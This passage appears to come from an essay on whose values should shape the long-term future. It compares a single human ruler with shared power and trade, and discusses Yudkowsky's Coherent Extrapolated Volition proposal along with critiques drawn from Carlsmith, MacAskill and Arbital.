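So far, we have assumed that the ruler is picked at random. Suppose 90 of 100 people share Ngozi's considered ideals and ten reject them. There is then a 10% chance that a randomly picked ruler would reject them. But if those ten are ruthless, and each is nine times as likely to seize power as each of the other 90, the chance is 50%. A survey of all 100 would give the same result in both cases.

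In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, and that learning someone has taken over the world should make us think much worse of that person. A commenter reports that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably still better than an AI one. That may be true, but a human ruler could still be much worse than the average citizen.

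When one person shapes the future, rare values can matter more than average ones. Suppose 99% of possible rulers would create a future worth 1, and 1% would create one worth −100. A randomly chosen ruler is then worth −0.01 on average, slightly worse than no future at all. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* uses a similar example to explain why negotiations over the future shouldn't assume that, without a deal, a random person becomes dictator. A survey analyst can safely ignore the six Jordanians who called political violence justifiable, some of whom may have misread the card, but someone worried about who might seize power can't dismiss such people so easily.

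The ruler may also never reflect. If so, he will act on his current attitudes and habits, even if everyone would agree after reflection. His values could change for reasons other than argument, too. A commenter on *Alignment to Evil* doubts that a dictator's concern for others would steadily grow, and suggests that he might become more callous instead.

How much others lose also depends on how the ruler treats people who disagree. If Lars ruled, he might legalise euthanasia and let Grace refuse it, whereas Grace might ban it for everyone. They disagree just as much in either case, but Lars would leave Grace more freedom than she would leave him, though she would still object to what other patients did.

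Two people can also have the same values but want incompatible things. Two men who both rate their own power as very important would look the same in a survey, but each would lose almost everything if the other ruled. Carlsmith makes the same point about egoists, whose shared selfishness puts them in conflict.

### Dividing the future

Some of what people lose under one ruler they would lose under any arrangement, because they disagree. Suppose 100 people have completely different ideals, and each gets what they want in proportion to the resources devoted to their ideal. If one person chosen at random takes everything, each has a 1% chance of getting 100% of what they want. If they divide the resources equally, each is certain to get 1%, which is the same on average.

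The average changes if returns diminish. For example, if the value each person gets rises with the square root of their share, each person's 1% of the resources brings 10% of the value they could have had, ten times the average under a random ruler. With trade, they could do better still. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that people with ordinary tastes turn the Milky Way into a pleasant place to live, while total utilitarians get all the other galaxies we can reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, because the first group needs only one galaxy. A survey that measured only how much the two groups disagreed would not show that both could get most of what they want.

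Moorhouse and MacAskill think that partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a great future. This route works only if people with good values have something to trade. If one person in a hundred would reach the right view, a single ruler chosen at random has a 1% chance of being such a person. If 100 randomly chosen people share power, the chance that at least one of them would reach it is 63%.

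But sharing power creates another danger, because someone could threaten to create something terrible unless others gave up resources. If people spent 1% of all resources carrying out such threats, and the harms counted 100 times as much as the same amount of good, the future would be worse than nothing. A single ruler would have no rivals to threaten. Taking all this into account, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be.

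### One AI for many people

One AI could shape the future without imposing one person's ideals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and leave people's options open where it couldn't predict what they would decide. Its programmers would get no more say than anyone else.

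Yudkowsky would require more agreement to steer humanity towards a specific future than to avoid one. He would also count how strongly people feel, so a firm wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a muddled preference held by 60%. In the Arbital example, nearly everyone would agree that an AI shouldn't turn them into paperclips, but they wouldn't agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclip outcome and not interfere with toppings.

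Applied to the six questions, this could protect people from futures that nearly everyone would hate, even if they agreed on only two or three answers. But it might never lead to the narrow range of futures that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider great, because it would leave the disputed questions open. Someone who cares most about avoiding disaster will accept that tradeoff, but a total utilitarian who expects most of the value to come from one specific kind of experience may not.

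Extrapolating everyone's wishes doesn't guarantee a decent result, either. Arbital discusses the possibility that 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would happily own artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, it proposes letting the people who contributed to the project reject the whole result, but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the wishes that people would act on without regard for everyone else if they had the power. This veto would give the contributors' values more weight than other people's after all.

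Deciding whose wishes to extrapolate is also a moral choice. Yudkowsky's proposal covers all living humans. A commenter on the Arbital page lists possible objectors, including one who would count everyone who has ever lived and another who would count future generations. The choice could change the result a great deal, and the AI can't make it by extrapolating humanity's wishes, because the extrapolation can't start until the group is chosen.

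Carlsmith doubts that comparing people by what each would do with unlimited power is a good way to think about the problem. If small differences in values were enough to make the outcome terrible, a person should trust nobody but herself, and perhaps not even herself next year, since a book or a love affair might change her values. He doesn't accept this, and thinks a great many people would create a far better world than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. People already live with neighbours whose ideals they don't share, partly because laws, rivals and elections stop anyone from imposing their own ideals on everybody.

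A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that if other people's different values were a serious threat in themselves, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, because each new person slightly reduces their share of power. Yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion, because the additional people grow food, invent medicines and write songs, and no single one of them has the power to decide everything.
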